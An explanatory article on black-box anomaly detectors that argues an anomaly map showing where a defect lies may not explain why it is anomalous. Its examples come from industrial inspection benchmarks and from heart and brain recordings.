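# Explaining black-box anomaly detectors: why showing where an anomaly lies may not tell users why it is one

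## What does an anomaly detector report, and how does it locate an anomaly?

Anomaly detection uses statistics or machine learning to find observations that do not fit an established pattern. Banks use it to catch fraudulent card payments, network operators to catch intrusions, and manufacturers to catch damaged parts. Medical researchers have applied it to patients' scans and recordings. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Normality depends on the setting, so a mean daily temperature below freezing would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but ordinary in Antarctica.

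An anomaly detector models normal data and scores how far a new input departs from it. Many detectors also mark which pixels, sensors or moments of the input look wrong, which researchers call localisation. Ji, Xue and colleagues (2024) argued in *AR-Pro* that, when the data are complex, such marks may not satisfactorily explain why the detector flagged the input.

### Learning from normal examples

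A classifier for known defects learns from labelled examples of each kind. Engineers collect photographs of scratched, dented and sound parts, label them, and train a network to tell the categories apart. A hospital team can do the same with diagnoses. The trained classifier outputs the name of a category. This method requires that the defects occur often enough to photograph and come in few enough kinds to list.

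Developers usually lack labelled examples of anomalies. Ruff and colleagues point out that anomalous events are often very rare, that most datasets do not label which items are anomalous, and that anomalies vary too much for anyone to model them completely. Normal examples are plentiful, for instance on a production line, so developers model those and treat departures from the model as anomalies. In the notation of Ruff and colleagues, p⁺(x) is the probability density of normal data at the point x, and the anomalies are all points where p⁺(x) ≤ τ for some small threshold τ.

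That definition doesn't mention specific anomalies such as scratches or tumours, so a detector can flag a defect that nobody has seen before but can't identify what kind of anomaly it is. It can also flag harmless differences. In biomedical data, normal people often differ from each other as much as they differ from patients, and a change of lighting or recording device can alter what normal data look like.

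### Reconstruction error

One family of detectors reconstructs each input and measures the error, usually with an autoencoder. *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Images and Videos* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an autoencoder as a neural network that learns a compact representation of its input and reconstructs the input from it. Developers train the network only on normal examples, hoping that it will therefore reconstruct normal regions well and anomalous regions badly.

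Suppose three sensors give the readings (5, 2, 9) and the network reconstructs them as (5, 2, 4). The differences are 0, 0 and 5. Their squares, 0, 0 and 25, are the local scores, and the sum of these, 25, is the anomaly score of the whole input. A perfect reconstruction would have given a score of zero.

For a photograph, the local scores form an anomaly map with one value per pixel, usually displayed as a heatmap over the image. For sensor logs, the map has one value per sensor at each time step. One of the datasets in *AR-Pro* uses windows of 100 time steps from 51 sensors, so each window contains 5,100 readings to score.

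Ji and colleagues observed that many detectors share this structure, and they wrote it down in a general form that they call linear decomposition:

s(x) = α₁(x) + ... + αₙ(x) + β(x)

Here x is an input with n parts, s(x) is its anomaly score, αᵢ(x) is the local score of part i, and β(x) is a term for the input as a whole. In the sensor example, the α terms are 0, 0 and 25, and β is zero. β can be nonzero in normalising flows, which are networks that estimate how probable an input is by transforming it into a simple known distribution. Their local score is −log pᵢ(x), where pᵢ(x) is the probability of part i, and β corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around x. The map shows only the local scores, so it leaves out any part of the score that comes from β.

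Newer systems often reconstruct features instead of raw pixels. A feature is a number that a pretrained network computes to describe a patch of the image. One such system is INP-Former, a 2025 detector that Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained and tested in *Reproducing INP-Former*. It extracts a few typical normal patterns from the test image itself, uses them to rebuild the features, and maps the mismatch between the original and rebuilt features. The design assumes that most of a defective image is still normal.

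### Distance to the nearest normal patch

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore. It stores a large sample of what normal patches look like and compares each new patch with that sample, without using reconstruction.

To build the store, Roth and colleagues use a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of natural photographs, to convert every normal training image into a grid of feature vectors, one per patch. They take the vectors from the network's middle layers, because the deepest layers have lost much of the positional detail and are biased towards ImageNet's categories. They blend each vector with its immediate neighbours to add context, then put all the vectors into a memory bank. In the set-up of *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), each image yields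 784 patches, so a product with 200 to 300 training images fills the bank with about 200,000 vectors. Roth and colleagues shrink the bank by repeatedly choosing to keep the vector farthest from those already kept, so that unusual normal patches remain represented. Cutting the bank to 1 per cent of its size barely reduced accuracy.

A new image goes through the same network. For each of its patches, PatchCore finds the nearest vector in the bank and records the distance, which serves as the local score. Putting the distances back in their positions, enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph and smoothing it produces the anomaly map. The score of the whole image starts from the largest of these distances:

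s* = max over patches p of ( min over stored vectors m of ‖p − m‖ )

A final adjustment raises the score if the nearest stored patch was itself a rarity among the normal ones.

Roth and colleagues use a maximum because a single anomalous patch is enough to make the image anomalous. As a result, PatchCore's local distances do not add up to its score, and it does not fit the additive pattern that Ji and colleagues describe. Choosing a maximum over a sum affects which inputs raise an alarm. For example, an input with local scores (9, 9, 9) ranks slightly above one with (0, 0, 25) under a sum (27 against 25), but far below it under a maximum (9 against 25). Faint discolouration across a whole surface therefore counts for much less under a maximum than under a sum.

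### From a map to a mask

Scores and maps give degrees of abnormality, but a production line needs a yes-or-no decision. The operator sets a threshold on the anomaly score, and the system flags every input that scores above it. A separate threshold on the local scores turns the map into a binary mask, with a 1 wherever αᵢ(x) ≥ τᵢ and a 0 elsewhere. In the sensor example, a threshold of 10 gives the mask (0, 0, 1), which marks the third sensor.

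Choosing the threshold is difficult when no defects are available to calibrate it. Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) used only normal images to set it in *SuperADD*, a descendant of PatchCore built for a 2026 competition. They held back an eighth of the training images, computed their distance maps, found the value that 95 per cent of the map entries stay below, and multiplied it by a factor between 1.3 and 1.5. SuperAD, the system they started from, set its thresholds using the correct answers for the test images, which a factory does not have when it installs a detector.

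Roming and colleagues then clean up the mask by bridging small gaps between marked areas and filling enclosed holes. On one photograph of sheet metal, their threshold kept only part of a scratch, and the bridging step joined the remaining pieces into one connected region. The outline a user sees therefore depends partly on the engineers' settings.

### Why a detector with a map is still a black box

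A black box is a model whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Users can follow the last steps of both mechanisms, which are a subtraction and a square in one and a distance and a maximum in the other, but not the steps before them. For example, anyone can check that 9 minus 4 is 5, but users cannot tell why the network reconstructed the third reading as 4 rather than 6, because that depends on weights it learned during training, which no user can interpret.

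PatchCore is somewhat more transparent, since the nearest stored patch comes from a real photograph that an engineer could look up. But it measures the distance between the two patches using features that nobody chose or named. SuperADD takes its features from a network with about 840 million parameters. The map also shows only how far a patch is from its nearest normal neighbour, not in which direction, so a crack and a shadow that are equally far from normal look equally bright.

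Defects push a patch away from its normal reference, but so do permitted manufacturing variation and changes in background, lighting or viewpoint, so the signal may mix evidence of a defect with variation that should not matter. De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) raise this problem for PatchCore in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* and respond by editing its internal features. Wang and colleagues expect an explainable detector to give "appropriate and faithful reasons" for its decisions, but a map of distances gives only magnitudes.

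### How well current detectors detect and localise

Most published accuracy figures for industrial images come from a few public datasets. MVTec AD, from 2019, has 5,354 images of 15 kinds of product and surface. *SPot-the-Difference Self-Supervised Pre-training for Anomaly Detection and Segmentation* (2022) introduced VisA, which has 10,821 images of 12 kinds of object, 1,200 of them anomalous. By 2025 the leading methods often differed by less than a percentage point on both. In response, *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced more than 8,000 images in eight harder scenarios, including transparent and overlapping objects, extremely small defects and lighting changes. MVTec, the company that made the dataset, keeps the correct masks for part of the test images secret and scores submissions on its own server.

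Detection means telling anomalous images from normal ones. The usual measure is image-level AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous image above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. De Santis and colleagues tested PatchCore with a recent feature network and measured 0.986 on MVTec AD and 0.644 on MVTec AD 2. Liang and Osorio Rivera found a similar drop for INP-Former, which relies on reconstruction, from 0.997 to 0.634. On MVTec AD 2, the harder dataset, both detectors rank a defective image above a normal one slightly less than two-thirds of the time.

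Localisation has its own measures. Pixel-level AUROC is AUROC computed over individual pixels. AU-PRO measures how much of each separate defect the mask covers, giving small defects the same weight as large ones. It averages this coverage over a range of thresholds, by convention those at which the detector wrongly marks up to 30 per cent of normal pixels.

| Dataset | PatchCore, image AUROC (De Santis and colleagues) | INP-Former, image AUROC (Liang and Osorio Rivera) | INP-Former, pixel AUROC | INP-Former, AU-PRO |
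|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.950 |
| VisA | 0.895 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| MVTec AD 2 | 0.644 | 0.634 | 0.880 | 0.549 |

The last row shows that a detector can be much better at locating defects than at identifying defective images. For wall plugs, one of the eight products in MVTec AD 2, INP-Former's pixel AUROC was 0.838, but its image AUROC was 0.461, slightly worse than chance. This could happen if defects score higher than most of the background but a few spots on defect-free images score just as high. A user would then see a plausible hot spot on nearly every image, defective or not.

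Pixel AUROC also overstates the accuracy of the map itself. If a scratch covers a thousand pixels of a million-pixel photograph, a detector that marks the whole scratch and 1 per cent of the undamaged pixels has a pixel AUROC of at least 0.99, yet about ten in every eleven pixels it marks are wrong. Heckler-Kram and colleagues consider the 30 per cent limit in AU-PRO too lenient for industrial inspection and use 5 per cent. With the 5 per cent limit, INP-Former's AU-PRO on the public test images of MVTec AD 2 drops from 0.549 to 0.267.

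The F1 score is stricter still, because it is calculated from one finished mask. It combines precision, the share of marked pixels that are really defective, with recall, the share of defective pixels that the detector marked. On the hidden test images of MVTec AD 2, Roming and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.574 under the lighting of the training images and 0.544 under mixed lighting, ahead of the best entries from the previous year's competition. Their results for single products ranged from 0.885 for fabric to 0.116 for cans. They list PatchCore at 0.037, although its published AU-PRO on the hidden images, under the 5 per cent limit, is 0.419. The runs may differ in their settings, but such a large gap suggests that PatchCore ranks the pixels fairly well and that its threshold is set in the wrong place.

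There is little left to gain on MVTec AD. Roth and colleagues reached a pixel AUROC of 0.981 in 2021, and INP-Former reaches 0.985. *FATE* (2026) calls the dataset nearly saturated. It reports its own largest gains in detection, on other datasets, while a rival family of methods remains better at ranking pixels. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) likewise reports the highest image AUROC in its MVTec AD comparison, 0.990, but its pixel AUROC of 0.973 is below a competitor's 0.979. Buyers might reasonably choose different systems depending on whether they need reliable detection or reliable localization.

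Detectors with near-perfect average results can still miss defects. Liang and Osorio Rivera took the 250 images in MVTec AD with the smallest defects and set a threshold two standard deviations above the average score of normal images. Only 63.6 per cent of the 250 images scored above it. They used one threshold for all 15 products, so differences between products explain some of the misses.

Sometimes the map misses an anomaly entirely. *Flownomaly* (2026) reports that its map stayed blank for a cable with two wires swapped and for a circuit board with a component missing. Each stretch of wire looked normal by itself, and the gap on the board exposed a background that also appears in normal images. These are logical anomalies, which break rules about how parts are arranged or how many there are, so a patch-by-patch comparison has no damaged surface to find. Roming and colleagues had similar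 trouble with empty vials and with pieces broken off wall plugs.

*CDGP* (2026) compares detectors trained only on normal images with classifiers that also learned from images labelled as defective. On MVTec AD 2, an ordinary classifier scored a perfect image AUROC of 1.00, against 0.856 for EfficientAD, the best of the normal-only detectors. On KSDD2, a set of surface-defect images, EfficientAD did better than the classifier, scoring 0.956 against 0.909. The perfect score calls for some caution because the comparison used its own training and test split of MVTec AD 2, on which even PatchCore reached 0.828, far above the 0.644 that De Santis and colleagues measured. MVTec AD 2 also includes shots of the same physical scene under several kinds of lighting. De Santis and colleagues kept all shots of a scene on one side of their split because near-copies on both sides would make the task easier.

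Detecting anomalies is even harder in factories and warehouses. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a study from the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chipmaker Intel, criticizes the popular datasets because they come from controlled laboratories and contain artificially created defects. It reports that new methods often perform markedly worse in production or need impractical amounts of computing. On *Kaputt* (2025), a large defect dataset with widely varying items and poses, none of the anomaly detectors tested exceeded an AUROC of 0.57.

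## Why may the location of a manufacturing defect not explain it?

A detector can mark exactly the right spot on a product, and the person looking at it may still not know what is wrong there. Ji and colleagues rest their case for a different kind of explanation on this possibility. Their argument has three premises, though they leave the second unstated:

1. Many anomaly detectors can mark which parts of an input are anomalous.
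2. A satisfactory explanation enables its user to say why the input is anomalous.
3. When the data are complex, a user who knows the location may still find it hard to say why.

They conclude that, for complex data, the location may not be a satisfactory explanation. Their manufacturing example is the printed circuit board, where inexperienced workers may find subtle defects hard to understand. Because they claim only that the location "may" not be enough, one convincing case establishes the conclusion, and a case where the location explains everything does not refute it. But we can't tell from the argument how often the location is not enough.

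The evidence for the circuit-board example is weak. Ji and colleagues cite *SPot-the-Difference Self-Supervised Pre-training for Anomaly Detection and Segmentation*, which introduced the VisA dataset and lists damaged, millimetre-sized components on a complex board among the difficulties of automatic inspection. The paper supports the claim that the defects are small and the boards crowded, but not the claim about what workers understand. Ji and colleagues did not test workers either. Their experiments measured anomaly scores and how closely repaired images resembled the originals.

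The premise about localisation is better supported, although not by their own detector. Its pixel AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.92 on VisA's four circuit boards, and they say they did little tuning. INP-Former did far better on VisA as a whole, so the low figures probably have more to do with their detector than with the boards.

### Five questions about a flagged part

"Why is this anomalous?" can mean several things. The middle column gives invented example answers for a real defect in VisA, a lump of molten metal on a board.

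| Question | A possible answer | Does an anomaly map answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the anomaly? | Between two pins of a chip | Yes |
| What kind of anomaly is it? | Molten metal | No |
| Which norm does it break? | No metal may connect those pins | No |
| What made the detector score it highly? | The patch is unlike any stored normal patch | Partly |
| What caused it in production? | Too much solder | No |

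A system may not be equally good at locating, classifying and analysing defects. *Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection via Knowledge-Guided Latent Reasoning* (2026) scores these tasks separately for models that take images and text. One of these models, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 81.1 for analysing defects, 69.5 for classifying them and 64.4 for locating them, which is the task that anomaly maps are made for.

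Identifying the kind of anomaly can matter more than finding it. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for plastic vials on a pharmaceutical line. Handling the vials often creates harmless bubbles in the liquid, and older inspection programs had trouble telling moving bubbles from foreign particles. If a heatmap marks a spot in the liquid, the operator still has to decide whether it is a bubble or a particle.

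Older inspection programs had the advantage of a written norm. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization for Visual Quality Inspection* (Bergmann, 2022) gives the example of a program that measures a part's diameter and rejects the part if the diameter is outside a set range. Such a program could report that the diameter is 10.4 mm and the limit 10.2 mm, which fully explains the rejection. But engineers need to write new rules for each product, and the program may miss defects they did not anticipate. A detector trained on normal images largely avoids both problems, but it has no written norm to report.

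An anomaly map partly explains the score by showing which regions have high local scores, but it does not show which properties of those regions mattered. Sometimes it doesn't even show the quantity used to make the decision. Ferrari and colleagues' detector rejects a patch when its structural similarity to the reconstruction is too low. Structural similarity compares patterns of brightness and contrast. The heatmap instead shows the difference in brightness at each pixel, so its brightest spot may not be where structural similarity was lowest.

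A photograph often cannot show what caused a defect in production. In an example from *IADGPT* (2025), the input is a photograph of a candle with a chunk of wax missing. The model's output explains that the candle is abnormal because its surface should be intact, and gives incomplete filling or damage after production as possible causes. Both causes are consistent with the photograph, and a more accurate map of the defect would not help to choose between them.

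### Too high or too low?

Maps based on squared error also leave out the direction of the deviation. In the earlier example with three sensors, the network reconstructed the third reading as 4 when the sensor had measured 9. Now suppose the sensor had measured −1:

(9 − 4)² = 25

(−1 − 4)² = 25

The two inputs get the same local scores, anomaly score and mask. An engineer would want to know which occurred, because pressure that is too high usually calls for a different repair than pressure that is too low. Similarly, for a photograph, these outputs don't show whether a spot is lighter or darker than it should be.

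Ferrari and colleagues use the absolute difference, which is 5 in both cases, so their heatmaps lose the sign as well. They then rescale each heatmap so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. This also removes the size of the deviation, so differences of (0, 0, 5) and (0, 0, 50) both become (0, 0, 1).

For detectors that reconstruct raw readings or pixels, the problem is in the display, and developers could easily fix it by showing the signed difference or printing "expected 4, measured 9" next to the mark. PatchCore is harder to fix because a signed difference between its unnamed features would mean nothing to a user. Even with "expected 4, measured 9" on the display, the engineer wouldn't know why 4 is the right value.

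### A scratch on plain metal

Showing where a defect lies explains the most when its surroundings show what normal looks like. Nearly everyone knows that a sheet of plain metal should look much the same everywhere, so once a scratch is highlighted, the user can see what kind of defect it is and why it is abnormal. The user still can't tell from the location whether the scratch is deep enough to matter or which machine made it.

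Bergmann calls such defects structural anomalies, meaning new visual structures that are confined to a small region and do not occur in the normal data. Ruff and colleagues accept highlighting as a satisfactory explanation when an anomaly consists of an abnormal pattern.

According to *VID-AD* (2026), most inspection datasets, including MVTec AD and VisA, focus on defects that are visible in the pixels or the texture. Researchers have therefore measured localisation mainly on the defects that location explains best. A high score on these datasets is weak evidence that a map would explain other kinds of anomaly.

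### A circuit board in front of a new worker

Molten metal on a circuit board is also a structural anomaly, but the surroundings help much less. The boards in VisA carry transistors, capacitors and chips, which differ from one another, and plenty of the metal on a board belongs there. A new worker who sees a mark around a shiny spot needs to know which shiny spots are normal, and the map doesn't show this. The case therefore supports the third premise for people who have not yet learned the norm.

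With a picture of a defect-free board for comparison, the worker could see that the lump is extra. The paper that introduced VisA compares defect detection to the spot-the-difference puzzle, in which players look for small differences between two nearly identical pictures. An anomaly map marks the difference on one picture but doesn't include the other. Even with both pictures, the worker might be unsure whether the difference matters, since pictures of defect-free boards also vary slightly in position and lighting.

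### Missing and surplus parts

With logical anomalies, such as a missing or surplus part, the location itself can become unclear. MVTec released a dataset for this problem, MVTec LOCO AD, with 3,644 images of five products. The test images include 575 normal ones, 432 with structural anomalies and 561 with logical anomalies. Bergmann lists the rules that normal images follow, among them:

- Each compartment of a box of pushpins holds exactly one pushpin.
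- A screw bag holds two washers, two nuts, one long screw and one short screw.
- A breakfast box holds two tangerines and one nectarine.
- The icon on a juice bottle matches the juice inside.

Even a missing pushpin, which clearly belongs to one compartment, caused difficulty for the people labelling the images. One detector might mark the whole empty compartment and another only an area the size of a pushpin, and Bergmann considers both answers equally good. The labels therefore cover every area that could be the cause of the anomaly, and a detector gets full marks once it has covered enough of it. For a single labelled region, the measure is:

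saturated overlap = min(correctly marked pixels / s, 1)

Here s is the number of pixels a detector must mark to get a full score. Suppose a compartment covers 6,000 pixels and a pushpin 1,500, and s is 1,500. A detector that marks any 1,500 pixels of the compartment scores 1, while the ordinary measure of overlap would give it 0.25. The rule is sensible for scoring detectors, but it implies that no particular set of pixels is the anomaly.

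For other logical anomalies, even the approximate location is undefined. Bergmann illustrates this with artificial images that normally contain one black circle at a random position. If an image contains two, either circle would be normal without the other. A detector that examined small regions separately marked neither circle. An autoencoder that compressed the whole image marked both, but also marked many places in a normal image.

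Sugawara and Imamura (2024), in *PUAD*, call anomalies with no clear location "unpicturable". If a screw is missing from a bag of loose parts, people cannot decide where to mark its absence, and the official annotation covers the entire bag. If a breakfast box contains three tangerines, any of them could be the one that should have been a nectarine. If the icon on a juice bottle does not match the juice, the fault could be in the label or the juice.

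Sugawara and Imamura found that EfficientAD, which computes its score from an anomaly map, failed completely on some of these images. They added a second score, computed without a map, that measures how far each feature's average over the whole image lies from its average in normal images. Averaging discards positions, but the averages can still shift when a screw is missing. Image AUROC for screw bags rose from 0.694 to 0.811.

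The gain came from a number that describes the whole image, like the β term in Ji and colleagues' formula, so no heatmap can display it. Detection has since improved, with SALAD, a detector that models how the parts of an object fit together, reaching an image AUROC of 0.961 on MVTec LOCO AD (Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj, 2025). As detectors get better at catching anomalies that cannot be pictured, users will receive more correct alarms that have no correct location to mark.

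This goes beyond the argument of Ji and colleagues, who describe a user who knows where an anomaly is but not why it is one. When the box holds three tangerines, the reason takes one sentence to state, but nobody can say where the anomaly is.

An experiment with a different kind of model suggests that the norm is the missing information. Lee (2026), in *Deciding Without Pointing*, tested Clef-flash, which answers questions about an image with probabilities and had seen no normal images of the products. Asked whether the product had a defect, it reached an image AUROC of 0.710 on the structural anomalies of MVTec LOCO AD but only 0.466 on the logical ones, slightly worse than guessing. When Lee added one sentence stating what a normal product contains, the AUROC for logical anomalies on the same images rose to 0.705.

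Only the ranking improved. At its default threshold, the model with the extra sentence flagged good products almost as often as anomalous ones. This is also only one model, and workers may benefit more or less from such a sentence. Still, Fučka and Skočaj, in *Logical Anomaly Detection using Large Language Models*, also observe that a single image is often not enough to identify a logical anomaly, so they give their system the rules for each product as text. Some detectors also report the missing norm to the user. For example, the one in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) gives the observed number of parts next to the normal number.

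### An all-black image

The hardest case to explain is an image that is anomalous because something normal is absent. Ruff and colleagues ask what the explanation should be when a detector that has learned what normal images are from MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black, receives an entirely black image. The image contains nothing abnormal to highlight.

If the anomaly is an all-black image among images of digits, marking every pixel would be misleading, because the corners of a normal digit image are black too. Marking the middle would be a little better, but digits differ in shape and no single pixel has to be white. A person would say that the image contains no digit, which is a statement about the whole image. Ji and colleagues propose asking what the image should have looked like, but that question has no single answer here, since any of the ten digits would make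 the image normal.

The detector may not raise an alarm at all. Ruff and colleagues point out that an autoencoder trained on digits can reconstruct an all-black image well, so a user would see the same blank map as for a normal digit. A similar problem occurs in manufacturing, where SuperADD had trouble with empty vials.

### A trained inspector with a reference image

One reply to Ji and colleagues is that factories employ people who know the product. A trained inspector who sees the mark and can compare the part with a picture of a sound one can usually give the reason. Someone who replies this way disputes the third premise, that a user who knows the location may still find it hard to say why, but accepts that detectors can localise and that an explanation should give a reason.

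The reply is strong for scratches and circuit boards. The inspector knows which metal belongs on the board, and the mark saves time searching for the lump. Ji and colleagues partly concede the point by limiting their example to inexperienced workers. Whether a map is a sufficient explanation then depends on who is looking at it, so a factory could train its staff instead of buying a different detector. Experiments, such as one with workers at a Siemens factory, can test how much the mark itself helps.

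A reference picture helps less when the parts are loose, because it shows one normal example and not the rule. Two defect-free bags of screws can differ almost everywhere because the parts lie in different positions. Sugawara and Imamura note that the arrangement of the fruit in a breakfast box does not matter as long as the numbers are right, but nobody could learn this from a single picture. A trained inspector who knows the rule can count the fruit and reject a box that wrongly contains three tangerines, even without an anomaly map, but then the explanation comes entirely from the inspector's training.

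The inspector also cannot tell what made the detector score the part highly. If a reflection triggered the alarm and the same area happens to have a faint scratch, the inspector will attribute the alarm to the scratch and reject the part, and the detector will appear to have worked. But it would have flagged a flawless part under the same lamp, and the inspector's knowledge of the product would not reveal that.

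## What does a marked segment leave unexplained in heart and brain recordings?

Ji and colleagues say that in recordings of brain activity and heart sounds, as with circuit boards, the location of an anomaly may not explain it. The evidence is often a duration, a rhythm or a relation between several traces, and even a doctor with years of training in reading such recordings still has to work out which of these made a marked segment abnormal.

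An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard recording lasts ten seconds and has twelve traces, called leads, each showing the activity from a different direction. At 500 readings per second per lead, it contains 60,000 readings. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) reports that this recording remains the most common input for ECG models. A normal heartbeat produces a small P wave as the upper chambers activate, a tall spike called the QRS complex as the lower chambers activate, and a broader T wave as the lower chambers recover.

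An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Doctors use it to find seizures and, between seizures, the brief spikes that point to epilepsy. A phonocardiogram records the sounds of the heart. Doctors listen to it for murmurs, the extra noise that turbulent blood flow makes.

### What counts as normal

Healthy people's ECGs differ from one another, unlike sound circuit boards of the same model, which carry the same parts in the same places. *A lightweight and robust method for electrocardiogram anomaly detection and localization* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes large differences between people and within a single recording. A resting heart rate of 50 beats a minute can be normal for an endurance athlete and a sign of disease in someone else. A detector that learns from many people's normal recordings has to treat the whole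 range as normal, so it may miss a value that is common in the population but abnormal for the patient.

Experts often disagree about what counts as normal. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, had 124 raters sort EEG segments from intensive-care patients into six categories. On average, two raters agreed only 52 per cent of the time. Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, asked eight specialist physicians whether short EEG samples contained epileptic spikes, and they disagreed on about 81 per cent of the samples. When a detector marks a segment that experts might dispute, a doctor can see that the detector classified it as abnormal, but not why.

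Sometimes an expert cannot explain why a segment is anomalous. In *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor* (2021), researchers paired ECGs from people of the same age. A network had overestimated one person's age by more than eight years and underestimated the other's by more than eight years. Three doctors tried to pick the ECG with the higher estimated age. Over 134 pairs, their majority vote was not significantly better than chance. Feedback did not improve their accuracy, which was 64.4 per cent before it and 45.5 per cent afterwards. The task was estimating age, not detecting anomalies, but the result suggests that networks can use ECG patterns that doctors do not recognise. If an anomaly detector relied on such a pattern, doctors would see nothing wrong in the segment it marked.

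### A PR interval of 260 milliseconds

The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. It measures how long the electrical signal takes to get from the heart's upper chambers to the lower ones, normally about 120 to 200 milliseconds in adults. Doctors call a longer delay first-degree atrioventricular block.

Suppose a patient's PR interval is 260 milliseconds. The best possible map would mark exactly the readings in that interval. An explanation would be "the PR interval is 260 milliseconds and the upper limit is 200", but the map contains neither number. A cardiologist can measure the interval but must first guess that its length is the problem. The same mark could mean that the P wave has an unusual shape or that the line after it is too low. A PR interval of 90 milliseconds, which is too short, would get the same kind of mark.

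A real detector may not mark the interval in the first place. Take four readings, 50 milliseconds apart, from the stretch after a P wave. A reconstruction network expects the spike at the second reading, but it comes at the fourth:

expected: (0, 10, 0, 0)

measured: (0, 0, 0, 10)

squared errors: (0, 100, 0, 100)

The map marks the second and fourth readings, one an ordinary flat stretch and the other an ordinary spike. The anomaly is the 100-millisecond delay, which a user would have to infer from the gap between the two marks.

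For standard intervals, developers could largely solve this problem by printing the measurement and the normal range next to the mark. Conventional ECG software already measures intervals and applies rules to them, but its interpretations are often wrong. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz cite a 2025 study that found errors in 39 per cent of automatically interpreted ECGs. A printed range also describes a population rather than the patient. A PR interval that has grown from 130 to 195 milliseconds in a year is still within the normal range, although the patient's doctor might want to know about the change.

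### Rhythms and relations between leads

In sinus bradycardia, the heart beats too slowly but each beat has a normal shape. No beat is more abnormal than any other, so an anomaly map could only mark the whole recording or nothing. In atrial fibrillation, the beats come at irregular times and the P waves are missing. The irregular timing shows only across a sequence of beats, and a missing P wave is hard to mark because there is no wave to highlight.

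Other diagnoses depend on several leads at once. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, give the example of a raised ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. In leads V2 and V3, this is not necessarily a sign of disease, but it becomes one when other leads show opposite changes or when the ECG contains abnormal Q waves, which suggest that the heart muscle is short of blood. A heatmap could mark all of these places, but it would not show that the raised segment matters because of the other findings.

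Arends and colleagues point out that highlighting even a single T wave can be ambiguous, because the highlight could refer to the wave's height, its shape or the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. A doctor would respond differently to each.

Part of the difficulty may come from the explanation methods. In *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, Di Martino and Delmastro (2022) observe that researchers mostly borrowed their methods for time series from work on images and text. These methods may overlook recurring patterns and correlations between channels. Di Martino and Delmastro add that even domain experts may struggle to understand the highlighted parts of some signals.

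### Five properties of a murmur

Doctors describe a murmur by its timing within the heartbeat, its shape (how the loudness rises and falls), its pitch, its quality (such as harsh or blowing) and its grade (how loud it is). Together, these features help doctors work out the likely disease. Most automatic systems report only whether there is a murmur, according to *Towards Automatic Heart Murmur Characterization from Multi-spot Phonocardiograms* (Nogueira, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026).

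Marking the murmur on a phonocardiogram would add one of the five properties, its timing. If the mark covered the whole stretch between the first and second heart sounds, a doctor could tell that the murmur lasts throughout the heart's contraction. But a soft, low, blowing murmur and a loud, high, harsh one could have the same mark. The doctor could tell them apart by listening to the recording, but then the explanation would again come from the doctor's training.

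Nogueira and colleagues trained classifiers to name all five properties, using recordings from 735 patients, about 85 per cent of whom had no murmur. Each patient had one recording from each of four places on the chest. The best systems made a separate prediction for each place and gave the patient the most severe of the four. Averaged over the categories of each property, these systems correctly identified 85.6 to 93.8 per cent of patients. A single network that produced all five descriptions at once, as an automatic report would ideally do, was correct for 72.6 to 79.4 per cent.

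These figures are probably optimistic, because Nogueira and colleagues report the best of many combinations of classifier and settings. Some categories are also small. Only 13 patients had a murmur that fades steadily, so one patient changes that category's result by almost eight percentage points. Still, the study shows that software can put much of the missing description into doctors' terms. The classifiers learned those terms from experts' descriptions of abnormal hearts, but a detector trained only on normal recordings is not trained on such descriptions.

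### The case for localisation

Zhou and colleagues take a more favourable view of marked segments. Their detector, MMAE-ECG, is a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of its input from the rest. It cuts a ten-second ECG into 40 segments and hides some of them. The team trained it on 8,167 normal ECGs. For a new recording, it makes 36 passes with different segments hidden and averages the prediction errors. The anomaly map shows how much each reading contributes to that average.

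On a public benchmark, MMAE-ECG reached an AUROC of 0.860 for detection and 0.749 for localisation. The localisation score was measured against abnormal readings that two cardiologists had marked in 400 recordings. Zhou and colleagues write that the maps give "an intuitive interpretation" of the model's predictions and indicate why it made its decisions.

A map that marks the anomalous segment is useful for many ECG tasks, which involve finding a brief deviation or an oddly shaped wave. If one beat in ten seconds looks different from the rest, a cardiologist who sees it highlighted will usually know what is wrong. The map also comes directly from the anomaly score, so it doesn't depend on a second method that estimates what the network was doing. Zhou and colleagues do not present the maps as a substitute for reading the waveform or for clinical judgement.

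But Zhou and colleagues did not test the maps with doctors, and their results suggest that the evidence is only partly local. The detector uses both the whole recording and short stretches of about a second. Detection fell from 0.860 to 0.825 when they removed the short stretches, and to 0.793 when they removed the whole-recording view. A segment can therefore get a high anomaly score because it does not fit something several seconds away. The map marks the segment that the network failed to predict, but not the other parts of the recording that shaped the prediction.

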